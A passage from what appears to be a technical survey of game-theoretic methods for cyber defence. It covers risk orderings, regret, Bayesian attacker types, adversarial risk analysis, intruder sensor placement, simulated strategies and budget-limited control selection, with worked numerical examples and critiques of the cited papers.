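Bürgin and colleagues suggest returning to established methods for games with several goals. In his thesis, Bürgin divides each loss distribution into segments and treats each segment as a separate goal. He then looks for a Pareto–Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can switch alone and do better on one goal without doing worse on another. A modeller can find such an equilibrium by giving every goal a positive weight and solving the weighted total as an ordinary game, so one always exists.

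Suppose in the counterexample a high loss counts w times as much as a medium one, and a low loss counts as zero. The defender should then use the first defence with probability 0.5 − 1/(8w). If w = 2, this is about 0.44. Compared with an equal mixture, the greatest weighted loss then falls from 0.85 to 0.81, while the greatest probability of a high loss rises from 0.3 to 0.325. Larger weights bring the strategy closer to the lexicographic one, but no finite weight reproduces it. The modeller must also specify how much worse a high loss is than a medium one, which cannot be determined from ratings alone.

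Bürgin's proposal builds on an adjustable version of the tail order by Ali Alshawish, one of his supervisors. Alshawish used segments to let organisations choose a less pessimistic attitude to risk. Rass and colleagues similarly recommend setting the boundaries of loss categories to reflect the organisation's appetite for risk. They mention a method that derives these boundaries from the shape of a utility function, which describes how bad the decision-maker considers each loss. Losses in the same category count as equal, so a wide top category makes the order less sensitive to small differences in the chance of the worst loss.

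### How much caution is reasonable

Bürgin calls the tail order "maximally risk-averse". Suppose the worst possible loss is €10 million. Under defence A, the loss is €10 million with probability 0.9% and €9 million otherwise. Under defence B, it is €10 million with probability 1% and zero otherwise. The tail order ranks A above B.

| Criterion | Defence A | Defence B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
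| Probability of the worst loss (tail order) | 0.9% | 1% | A |
| Average loss | €9.01m | €0.10m | B |
| Average of the worst 5% of cases | €9.18m | €2.00m | B |
| Average of the worst 1% of cases | €9.90m | €10.00m | A |

Wider segments can reverse the tail order's ranking. If the top segment contains every loss above €5 million, the loss falls in it every time under A and only 1% of the time under B, so the defender should choose B. If the top segment starts at €9.5 million, the defender should choose A again.

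In expected utility theory, the defender scores each outcome by how bad it is and chooses the defence with the lowest average score. Suppose no loss scores 0, a loss of €9 million scores d, and the worst loss, €10 million, scores 1. The average score is then 0.009 + 0.991d for A and 0.01 for B. A is better only if d is below 1/991, which means that losing €10 million must be more than 991 times as bad as losing €9 million.

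A ratio of this size may be reasonable if the worst outcome differs in kind from the others, as deaths do from a short stoppage. It is harder to defend on Rass's scale for stolen intellectual property. If a high loss is €600,000, the midpoint of its band, a defender facing the same probabilities should choose A only if a critical loss, the next category up, is as bad as losing €595 million. The argument that an organisation's normal resilience can absorb smaller losses doesn't justify the ratio here either, because it depends on those losses being small.

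Such caution also requires very accurate probabilities. A company would need about 150,000 observations of each defence to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 0.9% and 1% at the usual 5% significance level. When the probabilities are shares of six experts' ratings, the smallest possible difference is 17 percentage points, and one expert changing their rating can decide the ranking.

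No utility function can reproduce the tail order in general. Expected utility theory assumes continuity, which means that if one outcome lies between a better and a worse one, some gamble between those two is exactly as good as the middle outcome. The tail order violates this assumption because any gamble with a positive chance of losing €10 million is worse than a certain loss of €9 million, and a gamble with no such chance is better. *Games over Probability Distributions Revisited* cites this lack of continuity to explain why the counterexample has no equilibrium, so the extreme caution and the missing equilibria have the same cause. With expected utility, each cell again contains a single number and an equilibrium always exists.

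The averages of the worst cases in the table are examples of conditional value at risk, the average loss over the worst outcomes that make up a chosen share of the total probability. This measure reflects the size of the losses, and the organisation can adjust its caution by changing the share. At 5%, B has a much lower average loss than A, but the measure ignores everything outside the chosen share. A has the lower average for shares between 0.9% and about 1.01%, and the two defences tie at €10 million for smaller shares. In the game with losses 3, 4, 6 and 2, the average over the worst fifth of days can reach 6 under the ordinary mixed strategy and is at most 4 if the defender patches every day. Nash's theorem does not guarantee an equilibrium for this measure, because the worst-case average of a mixture of actions generally differs from the weighted average of the actions' own worst-case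 averages.

An organisation that cannot estimate the size of its worst loss can instead limit the probability of that loss and minimise the average loss within that limit. With a limit of 1%, it would choose B and lose €0.1 million on average, but a limit of 0.95% would force it to choose A and lose €9.01 million. It should therefore check what a slightly different limit would cost before fixing one.

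## Ranges of effectiveness and attackers with unknown aims or knowledge

The methods described so far need a probability for each outcome, but a defender may know only that a control's effectiveness lies within some range. The defender also may not know what the attacker wants, has learned or has achieved so far. According to *Game Theory and Uncertainty Quantification for Cyber Defense Applications* (Chatterjee, Halappanavar and colleagues, 2016), modellers typically use probability distributions for variation due to chance and intervals for missing knowledge.

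The two-asset game from the section on effectiveness shows how these choices affect the defender. In that game, a control that works with probability e can cover only one of two assets, which are worth 10 and 6.

### Planning for the worst case or the least regret

Suppose the defender knows only that e is between 0.5 and 0.8. Under the worst-case rule, the defender finds the largest expected loss each strategy could allow over that range and picks the strategy for which this loss is smallest. A weaker control never reduces the loss, so the largest loss occurs at e = 0.5. The defender covers the first asset with probability 0.875 and expects to lose at most 5.63.

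If e is really 0.8, this defender can lose 5.4, compared with 4.5 for a defender who knew e. The difference of 0.9 is the defender's regret. Under the minimax regret rule, the defender picks the strategy whose largest regret is smallest.

Let p be the probability of covering the first asset. For p between 0.69 and 0.875, the regret is 4.375 − 5p if e is 0.5 and 4.8p − 3.3 if e is 0.8. Both are 0.46 at p ≈ 0.78, and the regret there is smaller for every e in between.

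| Probability of covering the first asset | Loss if e = 0.5 | Loss if e = 0.8 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 (best if e = 0.8) | 6.56 | 4.50 | 0.94 |
| 0.78 (least regret) | 6.08 | 4.96 | 0.46 |
| 0.875 (worst case) | 5.63 | 5.40 | 0.90 |

The worst-case rule suits a defender who must keep the expected loss below a fixed limit, or who faces an attacker able to wait until the control is at its weakest. The regret rule is more reasonable when the organisation could bear any of these losses and wants to avoid giving up much at either end of the range. It can also distinguish between strategies when the range is very wide. If e could be anything from 0 to 0.8, the worst case is a useless control, which allows a loss of 10 whatever the defender covers, so all strategies are equally good under the worst-case rule. Under the regret rule, the defender covers the first asset with probability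 0.83 and has a regret of at most 0.68.

A drawback of the regret rule, however, is that adding an option the defender would reject can change which of the other options it picks. Suppose design A loses 5 whether its control is weak or strong, while design B loses 7 if the control is weak and 4 if it is strong. The largest regrets are 1 for A and 2 for B, so the defender picks A. Now add design C, which loses 12 if the control is weak and 2 if it is strong. C's largest regret is 7, so the defender rejects it, but its low loss with a strong control raises A's largest regret to 3. B's stays at 2, so the defender switches to B.

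### When only the attacker knows how well the control works

Suppose now that e is either 0.5 or 0.8, with equal probability. If neither side knows which, both can use the average of 0.65, and the defender expects to lose 5.06. But an attacker may have bought the same product and tested it in private. If the attacker knows e and the defender doesn't, the attacker prefers the first asset when the control is weak and the second when it is strong. For p between 0.69 and 0.875, the defender's average loss is then

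½(10 − 5p) + ½(1.2 + 4.8p) = 5.6 − 0.1p

The best choice is p = 0.875, with an expected loss of 5.51. The attacker's private knowledge therefore raises the defender's expected loss by 0.45. If the defender also learned e, the average loss would fall back to 5.06, so testing the control could reduce that loss by up to 0.45 per attack.

This is a Bayesian game, in which each player may have a type, meaning private information such as a test result, a goal or a set of tools. The players know the probabilities of the types, and each type has its own strategy. In a Bayes–Nash equilibrium, no type of either player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Here, the attacker who knows the control is weak attacks the first asset 97.5% of the time, and the attacker who knows it is strong always attacks the second.

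Types can also represent unknown aims. Suppose e is 0.8, and the attacker is either a saboteur who wants to do as much damage as possible or a thief who can sell only what is in the second asset. If the two are equally likely, the defender should cover the first asset with probability 0.69 and expect to lose 4.5, the same as if every attacker were a saboteur. Because the thief always attacks the second asset, the saboteur attacks the first 75% of the time, which keeps the overall share of attacks on it at 0.375. The defender's strategy changes only when the probability of a thief exceeds 0.625. At 0.7, the defender should always cover the second asset, for an expected loss of 3.84, but will lose 10 if the attacker is a saboteur.

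A drawback of a Bayesian game is that the modeller must specify payoffs for every type of attacker. A zero-sum table of four countermeasures and eight attack paths has 32 losses. With three types of attacker, each with their own goals, the modeller needs the same 32 losses, 96 attacker payoffs and two probabilities. Ermoliev and von Winterfeldt (2010), in *Risk, Security and Robust Solutions*, object that the defender must know exactly how the attacker's payoffs depend on the unknown quantities and exactly how likely each type is. They point out that most people cannot clearly distinguish between probabilities from about 0.3 to 0.5.

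Such small differences can change the solution abruptly. In the two-asset game, the defender should cover the first asset with probability 0.875 if the probability of a weak control is above 0.49, and with probability 0.69 if it is below. This jump does little harm, because near 0.49 the two strategies have almost the same expected loss. In games that are not zero-sum, a small error can do a lot of harm. In the deterrence example from the section on payoffs, a defender who estimated the attacker's cost at 2 when it was 1.9 would fail to deter the attack, and the defender's expected cost would almost double.

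Ermoliev and von Winterfeldt propose planning for the worst case over a set of probabilities instead of one estimate. If the probability of a weak control is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.5, the defender plans for 0.5 and covers the first asset with probability 0.875. This requires less precise information, but the result again depends on the choice of upper limit.

### Forecasting the attacker's choice

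In adversarial risk analysis, the defender forecasts the probability of each attack and picks the defence with the lowest expected loss, rather than solving for an equilibrium. If π(a) is the forecast probability of attack a, and L(d, a) is the expected loss from attack a under defence d, the defender chooses d to minimise Σₐ π(a)L(d, a). The defender can base the forecast on past experience, as *Insider threat modeling* (2019) explains, or derive it from a model of the attacker's reasoning.

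*Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) describes how a defender can forecast an attack without knowing the attacker's goals or beliefs. The defender assigns probabilities to the attacker's possible goals and beliefs. A computer draws one set from these probabilities, finds the best attack for an attacker who holds them, and repeats this many times. An attack's forecast probability is the share of draws in which it is best. The paper separates three kinds of uncertainty: chance in the outcome once both sides have chosen, ignorance of the attacker's goals and resources, and ignorance of how the attacker makes decisions, which might be by looking for an equilibrium, following a habit or choosing at random.

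Level-k thinking is one way to model the attacker's reasoning. A level-0 player doesn't think about the opponent, a level-1 player gives the best reply to a level-0 opponent, and so on. Banks and colleagues cite experiments in which people rarely went beyond level 2. The table applies this to the two-asset game with e = 0.8.

| Defender's forecast | Best defence | Expected loss if the forecast is right | Largest possible expected loss |
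|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker chooses at random (level 0) | Cover first asset | 4 | 6 |
| Attacker expects random coverage and attacks the first asset (level 1) | Cover first asset | 2 | 6 |
| Attacker expects the first asset to be covered and attacks the second (level 2) | Cover second asset | 1.2 | 10 |
| No forecast (equilibrium) | Cover first asset with probability 0.69 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

In this example, a defender who forecasts the attacker's behaviour correctly always does at least as well as at equilibrium, but one who misjudges the attacker by one level can lose far more. Suppose the defender expects the attacker to choose at random and always covers the first asset. If the attacker foresees this with probability x and then attacks the second asset, the expected loss is 4(1 − x) + 6x. Relying on the forecast is better than playing the equilibrium strategy only if x is below 0.25.

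Banks and colleagues raise several objections to equilibrium reasoning, though they concede that none is decisive. It usually assumes that each side knows the other's payoffs and beliefs, which is unrealistic when adversaries hide them. Experiments show that people often depart from it. It can lead to expensive protection against opponents who are less ruthless than the model assumes. A game may also have several equilibria, with no clear way to choose between them.

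Most objections to equilibrium strategies are weaker in zero-sum games. There, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a limit on the defender's expected loss even if the attacker is irrational or has different beliefs, and every equilibrium gives the same expected loss. The objection that the strategy can lead to a larger loss than necessary still applies, since a defender with a reliable forecast could lose 2 instead of 4.5. In games with separate payoffs, the equilibrium offers no such guarantee, and the defender has to judge the attacker's goals whether it uses an equilibrium or a forecast.

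The two approaches are more alike when the attacker sees the defence before acting, because the defender can then forecast the attacker's response to each defence separately. In an example from *A Bayesian-network-based cybersecurity adversarial risk analysis framework with numerical examples* (2021), the attacker gains 60 by attacking an undefended system but does best not to attack a defended one, so the defender defends. When the attacker's payoffs are certain, as here, the calculation is the same as in a Stackelberg game.

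Forecasting doesn't save much work. Banks and colleagues count three inputs for a defender who forecasts directly from experience (the defender's own losses, the probabilities of the outcomes and the forecast itself), compared with six for modelling an attacker who seeks an equilibrium.

### A forecast for a small company

*An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (Rios Insua, Couce-Vieira and colleagues, 2019) applies the method to a simplified case based on a Spanish document-management company with 60 employees and 90 computers. A competitor might try to win over the company's customers by flooding its website with traffic from many infected machines (a distributed denial-of-service attack). The competitor can make up to 30 attempts, each lasting a day. The company can rent protection that absorbs part of the traffic and buy a firewall, a fire-detection system, training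 and insurance.

The attacker's model has four main inputs. An attempt costs €792, the chance of detection is about 0.2% per attempt, and detection would cost around €2.43 million. The competitor's gain equals the business that the company loses. The competitor is also modelled as liking risk, and all these inputs except the cost of an attempt vary across 1,000 simulations for each level of protection.

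| Traffic absorbed (gigabits per second) | Cost | Forecast number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | 18 to 30 |
| 2 | €2,400 | 18 to 30 |
| 5 | €3,600 | 12 to 30 |
| 10 | €4,800 | 1 to 30, average 21 |
| 1,000 | €12,000 | 0 |

The best plan combines the strongest protection with the firewall, the fire-detection system and comprehensive insurance. The controls alone cost €15,750.

Whether the company needs the most expensive protection depends on the forecast for 10 gigabits per second, which looks fragile. With the company's own estimates of attack strength, only about 3% of attempts would get through. A successful attempt lasts four hours on average and moves about €40,600 of business to the competitor, so an average attempt gains the competitor about €1,200. But the competitor pays €792 per attempt and faces an expected penalty of €4,860. A competitor interested only in average profit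 would therefore give up, and the company could save €7,200 by choosing the cheaper protection. The forecast of an attack presumably comes from the competitor's assumed taste for risk and the extra uncertainty about attack strength. If the forecast is right, 21 attempts would cost the company about €25,000 on average, and the stronger protection is worth buying.

(These figures convert lost market share into euros. The printed formula leaves out the conversion and would give a loss of less than a euro.)

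Rios Insua and colleagues recommend checking whether small changes in the inputs alter the best plan, particularly because many inputs are judgements and the top plans score almost equally well. They do not report such a check. The competitor's attitude to risk would be a good input to test first.

### Players who make mistakes

Equilibrium models assume that players always choose a best option, even if it is only slightly better than the next. Under quantal response, players choose better options more often but not always. In the usual formula, a player chooses option i, with payoff Uᵢ, with probability

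exp(λUᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(λUⱼ)

The number λ measures how sensitive the player is to differences in payoff. At λ = 0 the player chooses at random, and as λ grows the player comes closer to always choosing the best option. With λ = 1, a player who can gain 5 from one attack and 4 from another chooses the better one 73% of the time.

The defender can try to exploit such mistakes, but the benefit may be small. In the two-asset game with e = 0.8, a defender facing an attacker with λ = 1 should raise the probability of covering the first asset from 0.69 to 0.71, which lowers the expected loss only from 4.5 to 4.48. An attacker with λ = 0.1 hardly responds to differences in payoff, so the defender should cover the first asset with probability 0.88, for an expected loss of 4.34. But if that attacker turned out to be fully rational, the expected loss would be 5.45, so the defender would risk losing about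 0.95 more to reduce the expected loss by 0.16.

The forecast also depends on how the modeller lists the attacker's options. If the table has one column for each of two assets, an attacker who chooses a column at random attacks the second asset half the time. Splitting attacks on that asset into two columns with equal payoffs raises the forecast to two thirds, although the network has not changed. An equilibrium strategy for the defender would stay the same.

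Defenders make mistakes too. Azim and Abdallah (2024), in *A Quantal Response Analysis of Defender-Attacker Sequential Security Games*, study a defender who divides a budget between two sites and an attacker who sees the division before choosing a target. They prove that an equilibrium with quantal responses exists, and that a more sensitive defender is at least as likely to choose the best division. (Their printed formula for the attacker has the wrong sign and would make the less damaging attack more likely, but the result about sensitivity concerns only the defender.)

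For example, suppose two sites are each worth 1, the budget is 2, and spending r on a site reduces an attack's chance of success to e⁻ʳ, where e ≈ 2.718. Dividing the budget equally limits the expected loss to 0.37, while spending it all on one site leaves the other open and leads to a loss of 1. If the defender can only divide the budget equally or spend it all on one site or the other, a defender with λ = 1 chooses the equal division 48% of the time and expects to lose 0.69. With λ = 5, the defender chooses it 92% of the time and expects to lose 0.42.

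Distorted probability weighting is a more systematic mistake. In prospect theory, a psychological account of decisions under risk, people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. A common formula replaces a probability P with exp(−(−ln P)^α), where α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.6, a person treats a 1% chance as 8% and a 90% chance as 77%. Azim and Abdallah mention earlier work that applies such weighting to the same two-site game.

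Suppose the sites are worth 10 and 6 and the budget is still 2. A defender who weighs probabilities correctly spends 1.26 on the first site and expects to lose 2.85 whichever site the attacker chooses. With α = 0.6, the defender underestimates how much extra spending reduces the chance of a successful attack, and so overestimates how much more money the first site needs to offset its higher value. The defender therefore spends 1.42 on the first site, the attacker chooses the second, and the expected loss rises to 3.35. These figures are calculated from the formula rather than observed in security staff. A defender can avoid the error by calculating how to divide the budget instead of relying on intuition.

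### An intruder who is already inside

In the games above, the attack begins after the defender has chosen, but a stealthy intruder may already have taken over part of the network by then. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (Kouam and Rass, 2026) studies a defender who doesn't know where the intruder is and treats every position short of the target as equally likely. The defender places a fixed number of sensors on an attack graph. When an intruder reaches a sensor, it always detects them and triggers repairs.

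The defender returns at random times, and in the experiments the intruder makes two moves on average between visits. The probability of completing at least n moves before the next visit is (2/3)ⁿ, which is 44% for two moves and 13% for five. The intruder chooses each move according to the current position, whereas in an earlier version of the game by Rass and others, the intruder had to commit to a whole path.

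Kouam and Rass compare intruders with three levels of knowledge. A fully informed intruder knows where the sensors are. A partly informed one has beliefs about their positions, which the defender may have shaped with misleading clues. An uninformed one treats all placements as equally likely. They test the method on two industrial robots and on Unguard, a deliberately insecure web application whose attack graph they produced with an AI agent. They compare their placements with random ones and with a rule of thumb that guards the shortest path. The table shows the intruder's probability of success against five sensors.

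| Network | Size of attack graph | Optimised placement | Shortest-path rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiR100 robot | 16 nodes, 24 links | 0.025 | 0.167 |
| Unguard | 33 nodes, 57 links | 0.09 | 0.275 |

On the MiR100 graph, the best placement was the same for all three kinds of intruder. Many starting points have only one route to a target, and one node lies on every route from one entry point to three of the four targets, so the intruder's knowledge makes little difference. Unguard has four largely separate lines of attack and no such bottleneck, so the best placement depended on what the intruder knew. The most useful sensors on Unguard were on components shared by several attacks, such as a database. With a single sensor, the intruder still succeeded with a probability of about 0.375.

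These probabilities are averages over the possible starting positions. An intruder at a node without a sensor, one step from a target, succeeds with probability 0.67 however well the rest of the network is protected. If undetected intruders tend to be deep inside the network, treating all positions as equally likely overstates the defence's effectiveness.

Restricting the defender to fixed placements also makes the defence less effective. Kouam and Rass adopt this restriction because randomised responses are often hard to carry out. In the small network that illustrates their method, an intruder succeeds with probability 0.8 on either of two short routes, through B and C, if it is unguarded, and with probability 0.35 on a longer route. The defender has one sensor, so an intruder who sees it can take an unguarded short route and succeed with probability 0.8. If the defender instead tosses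 a coin each round to choose between B and C, and can hide the result, the probability falls to 0.4, even if the intruder knows the odds.

The defender can do better still by predicting what the intruder believes. If the intruder thinks B is more likely to be guarded, they will choose C because it looks safer, and a sensor there will catch them. In their example, Kouam and Rass have the intruder choose B instead, which contradicts their formula. This does not change the size of the defender's advantage, because the two routes are equally good. But the advantage depends on the defender knowing the intruder's beliefs, and an intruder who suspects a trick can choose between B and C at random and succeed with probability 0.4.

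### Strategies computed in a simulator

Kouam and Rass keep the problem manageable by limiting what the defender can do. Games in which both sides act repeatedly with only partial information are much harder to solve, and Chatterjee and colleagues describe the general form as intractable. In *CyGym*, Lanier and Vorobeychik (2025) use a simulator to look for approximate solutions. The defender can scan for intruders, clean, update or disconnect machines, and restore saved copies. The attacker can explore the network and exploit weaknesses. The attacker knows which machines are compromised, but the defender sees only warning signs.

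The program starts with a few simple strategies for each side and finds an equilibrium among them. It then uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to look for a better reply for each player, adds these replies to the available strategies and solves the game again. The test case is modelled on Volt Typhoon, a state-sponsored campaign against US infrastructure. It has ten machines, 40% of which are compromised at the start.

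Lanier and Vorobeychik also give the attacker a zero-day exploit, treated as a private type. Both sides know the range of possible exploits, but only the attacker knows which one is available. This partly answers the complaint that game models assume a complete list of attacks, although the defender must still know what kinds of exploit are possible. The table shows average payoffs when the attacker uses the computed strategy, with higher numbers better for the player receiving them.

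| Defence | Defender, no zero-day | Attacker, no zero-day | Defender, zero-day | Attacker, zero-day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed strategy | −14.7 | 1,328 | −32.4 | 612 |
| No defence | −38.4 | 1,274 | −108.4 | 954 |
| Scan every 7 days, reset every 30 | −442.2 | 840 | −1,500.1 | 780 |

The computed defence was the best of these for the defender in both cases. Without a zero-day, however, the attacker gained more against it than against no defence, while the fixed schedule of scans and resets reduced the attacker's gains by over a third. In the simulator, the defender's score depends on the direct costs of scans and resets, the work completed and the number of compromised machines. The ranking of the defences therefore depends on how these are weighted, and a power company might weight them differently from an office.

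The attacker's payoffs were large partly because some machines were compromised from the start. Without a zero-day, an attacker who did nothing still earned 971 against the computed defence, 73% of what the computed attack earned. Lanier and Vorobeychik gave work a hundredth of its usual weight in the zero-day tests, so the results with and without a zero-day are not directly comparable. The lower attacker payoffs in the zero-day tests do not mean that a zero-day is a disadvantage.

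In the tests without a zero-day, random attacks earned the attacker about 1,044 against the fixed schedule, while the computed attack earned 840. An equilibrium strategy is a best reply to the opponent's equilibrium strategy, so it may do poorly against a defender who follows a simple routine.

### What simulation can and cannot validate

A simulation can reveal errors in a calculation, such as when a computed strategy does worse than a simple alternative against the opponent it was designed for. It can also show how the best strategy changes with the inputs. In CyGym, the defender scanned less as work became more valuable, as defensive actions became more expensive and as the network grew. These predictions are useful, but they describe the simulated game and may not hold for real networks.

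When CyGym's search finds no better reply, that is evidence but not proof that none exists. The search picks an action for each machine separately and then combines them, and Lanier and Vorobeychik acknowledge that it can miss attacks that work only when the attacker targets several machines together. The computed defence might be vulnerable to such an attack.

Simulation cannot show that real attackers have the assumed goals, tools or habits. Recorded intrusions, or exercises in which human testers attack a real network, can provide some evidence. For a fair test, the defender should write down the forecast beforehand and the testers should not know it. Even then, a single intrusion is weak evidence for or against a forecast probability of 20%, and hired testers may have different aims from criminals.

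More simulation runs reduce only random error. Kouam and Rass give a formula by which 738 sampled beliefs are enough to estimate an intruder's success against a given placement to within 0.05, with 95% confidence, if the model is right. But the model assumes that sensors never fail. In the small network with routes through B and C, a sensor that misses one intruder in five raises the intruder's probability of success under random placement from 0.4 to 0.48. More runs of a simulation with perfect sensors would only bring the estimate closer to 0.4.

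## Selecting a set of controls on a limited budget

Most of the games above let the defender use one countermeasure at a time, but an organisation usually runs several controls together. It has to decide which ones it can afford and how strictly to apply each. A table with a row for every affordable combination could answer both questions, but it quickly becomes too large. Fielder, Panaousis and colleagues (2016), in *Decision support approaches for cyber security investment*, put the number of rows at about 10¹⁵ for a case with 27 controls. They instead solve a small game for each control to decide how strictly to apply it, then use an optimisation program to choose the set.

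### A small game for each control

Each control has several levels, starting from 0 for "not used". For patching, level 2 might mean regular scans for missing patches and level 4 real-time scans. The attacker chooses a target, which is a vulnerability at a particular depth in the network. If the defender applies the control at level l and the attacker chooses target t, the expected damage follows the loss formula from the section on payoffs:

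S(l, t) = I(t) × T(t) × (1 − E(l, t))

Here I is the impact, T is a threat score and E is the effectiveness. Each level also has an indirect cost, such as slower systems, which adds to the loss. The model includes the purchase price only in the second stage.

An organisation may not be able to afford a control's top level, so Panaousis and colleagues solve a series of "control subgames". The first allows only level 0, the next allows levels 0 and 1, and so on. The equilibrium of each subgame is a plan the organisation could buy.

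In the following example, an attack on either of two targets does damage of 10 if there is no control.

| Level | Effectiveness, first target | Effectiveness, second target | Indirect cost | Total loss, first target | Total loss, second target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Basic | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 9 | 6 |
| Strict | 0.7 | 0.6 | 3 | 6 | 7 |

If the strict level is unavailable, the defender should always use the basic one. When all three levels are available, the attacker prefers the first target if the defender uses the basic level and the second if the defender uses the strict level. The defender should then use the basic level with probability 0.25 and the strict level with probability 0.75. The total loss is 6.75 whichever target is attacked, and this plan stops 57.5% of attacks on each target.

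Without indirect costs, the strict level would be better for both targets, so the defender would have no reason to mix levels. The same is true of any control whose higher levels are at least as effective against every target. When Fielder and colleagues removed the indirect costs in their comparison, only unmixed plans remained.

A mixture of 70% regular and 30% real-time scanning has been read as advice to scan the most important 30% of devices in real time. That may be sensible, but it differs from the strategy in the game, which gives every device the same chance of real-time scanning. Other mixtures are harder to carry out. In *Comparing Decision Support Approaches for Cyber Security Investment*, one solution applies the top level of secure configuration with probability 0.391, and the paper suggests using it about 40% of the time. That level adds secure storage for the master copies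 of system images, so an intruder could tamper with the copies during the other 60%.

### The knapsack stage

The second stage is a knapsack problem, which means choosing the most useful items under a cost limit. The items are the plans from the control subgames, and the program must choose exactly one plan for each control, including the option of leaving the control out. Fielder and colleagues judge a set by its most exposed target, since that is where they expect the attacker to strike. A formula that matches this aim is:

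minimise maxₜ I(t) × T(t) × Πⱼ (1 − Eⱼ(t)), subject to Σⱼ Γⱼ ≤ B

Here Eⱼ(t) is the effectiveness of the plan chosen for control j, Γⱼ is its price and B is the budget. The product assumes that controls fail independently, but they may not, as discussed earlier.

The formula in the 2016 article maximises the smallest remaining damage instead of minimising the largest, so the best solution would be to buy no controls. This is probably a notation error, because the surrounding text makes clear that the aim is to reduce damage. The formula also differs in adding up the controls' effectiveness, as noted earlier.

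Adding up the controls' success rates can lead to the wrong purchase. Suppose the budget covers either two controls that each stop 55% of attacks or one that stops 90%. The pair looks better because its rates sum to 110%. But if the two controls fail independently, they let through 0.45 × 0.45 ≈ 20% of attacks, twice as many as the single control. The article's discussion describes diminishing returns from overlapping controls, which a plain sum does not produce, so the article's software may combine controls differently.

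A mixed plan costs the weighted average of its levels. If the basic level in the example costs 1 and the strict one 3, the mixture costs 2.5, which may leave enough money for another control. This works for licences that an organisation buys per device, but not for a product with a single price.

### What separate games leave out

Each control subgame assumes that the defender has no other control. Suppose the defender in the example also buys a second control that stops 80% of attacks on the second target, does nothing for the first and has no indirect cost. The attacker will now choose the first target, where the mixed plan still leads to a total loss of 6.75. Always using the strict level would reduce this to 6, but the two-stage method cannot find this solution because it fixed the mixed plan before considering the second control.

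A single game with every affordable set of controls as a row avoids this problem. Fielder and colleagues compared it with the two-stage method on a case with 7 controls and 13 vulnerabilities. The single game generally protected the most exposed target better at low budgets, but its solutions were harder to follow. In a similar case in *Comparing Decision Support Approaches for Cyber Security Investment*, the single game's solution for a budget of 18 mixes four complete sets of controls, three of them with probabilities of 0.23, 0.355 and 0.413, while the two-stage method gives one set with fixed levels.

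The same paper reports that the two-stage method overtakes the single game at higher budgets when indirect costs are large. This comparison counts only damage, but the single game is also designed to limit indirect costs, so lower damage does not show that the two-stage solution is better overall.

### The budget experiment

Fielder and colleagues (2017) test how much errors in the inputs matter. They use 10 controls with up to five levels each and 13 vulnerabilities, and vary the inputs randomly around their estimated values. They raise the uncertainty from 0 to 25% in steps of five percentage points, and the budget from 5 to 25. They describe payoffs as probability distributions, as in the games covered earlier, but report results as average damage on a scale from 0 to 100.

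The budget affects average damage far more than the uncertainty does. Average damage is mostly between 35 and 45 with a budget of 5, 26 and 29 with 10, 19 and 22 with 15, and 13.2 and 14.2 with 25. With a budget of 25, adding uncertainty changes the average by at most 0.4, though it changes the chosen set considerably. The table shows the chosen level of each control at that budget. No set includes controls 5, 6 or 10.

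| Uncertainty | Control 1 | Control 2 | Control 3 | Control 4 | Control 7 | Control 8 | Control 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10% | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 15 to 20% | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 25% | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

Controls 1 to 4 appear in every row, and the authors recommend such common cores as a starting point. (Their summary gives control 4 a minimum level of 4 at this budget, but all their sets have it at level 3.)

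Uncertainty about prices also affects the choice. With a budget of 15, the only change between 20% and 25% uncertainty is that control 3 moves up a level, which should make the set more expensive. Fielder, König and colleagues explain in *Risk Assessment Uncertainties in Cybersecurity Investments* (2018) that a set that would otherwise exceed the budget can look affordable when prices are uncertain. An organisation that relied on such an estimate would overspend.

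That 2018 article is the journal version of the same study. It reports the same ranges of damage but counts 20 vulnerabilities instead of 13, so one of the two numbers is probably a mistake. It sets the variance of each error as a percentage of the estimated value, whereas the 2017 paper describes a single fixed variance. It also states that each average comes from 300 simulations and explains in more detail why the sets change.

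### Why the set changes but the damage does not

According to the 2018 version, control 1 covers half the vulnerabilities, and at its highest level it stops 95% of attacks on seven of them. No combination of other controls covers as much for the same price, so every set includes it. Controls 9 and 10 are about equally effective against the same vulnerabilities, so a small error can change which one is chosen, but choosing the wrong one does little harm.

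Suppose the budget covers only one of two controls. The first stops 60% of attacks and the second 58%, but the defender's estimate of each figure has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. These errors make the second control look better 44% of the time. Choosing it lets through only two more attacks in every 100, so the average number that succeed rises from 40 to 40.9. If the controls differed more, a wrong choice would let through more attacks but happen less often. With errors of this size, the average increase is never more than about 2.4 attacks per 100, however much the controls differ.

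### How far the result generalises

Fielder and colleagues conclude in the 2018 version that the method gives robust strategies even when the inputs are inaccurate. Their experiment supports this for errors that centre on the right value, have a similar spread for every control and are unrelated to each other. Errors in estimates for real controls may meet none of these conditions.

Bias does much more harm than random error. Suppose the second control in the two-control case really stops 35% of attacks, but its vendor's tests suggest 65% on average. With the same random errors as before, the defender chooses this control 64% of the time, and the average number of successful attacks rises from 40 to 56. The earlier section on effectiveness gave several reasons to expect bias, such as attackers moving to unprotected companies.

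When the effectiveness of some controls is estimated less precisely than that of others, choosing the controls with the highest estimates favours the poorly measured ones. Suppose one control is known to stop 60% of attacks, and another actually stops 50% but its rate has to be estimated. The second control will look better 2% of the time if its estimate has a standard deviation of 5 points, and 31% of the time if the standard deviation is 20 points.

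If every estimate is 20 points too high, the defender still chooses the better of two controls but suffers more damage than expected. Such shared errors also don't average out. Averaging thirteen estimates with independent errors of 10 points each reduces the error to about 2.8 points, but a 10-point error shared by all thirteen stays at 10.

Even unbiased, independent errors in the effectiveness estimates make the chosen controls look better than they are, because the program tends to pick controls that were overestimated. If ten controls each stop 50% of attacks and the estimates have a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest estimate is about 65% on average. A defender who chose that control would expect 35% of attacks to succeed, but 50% would.

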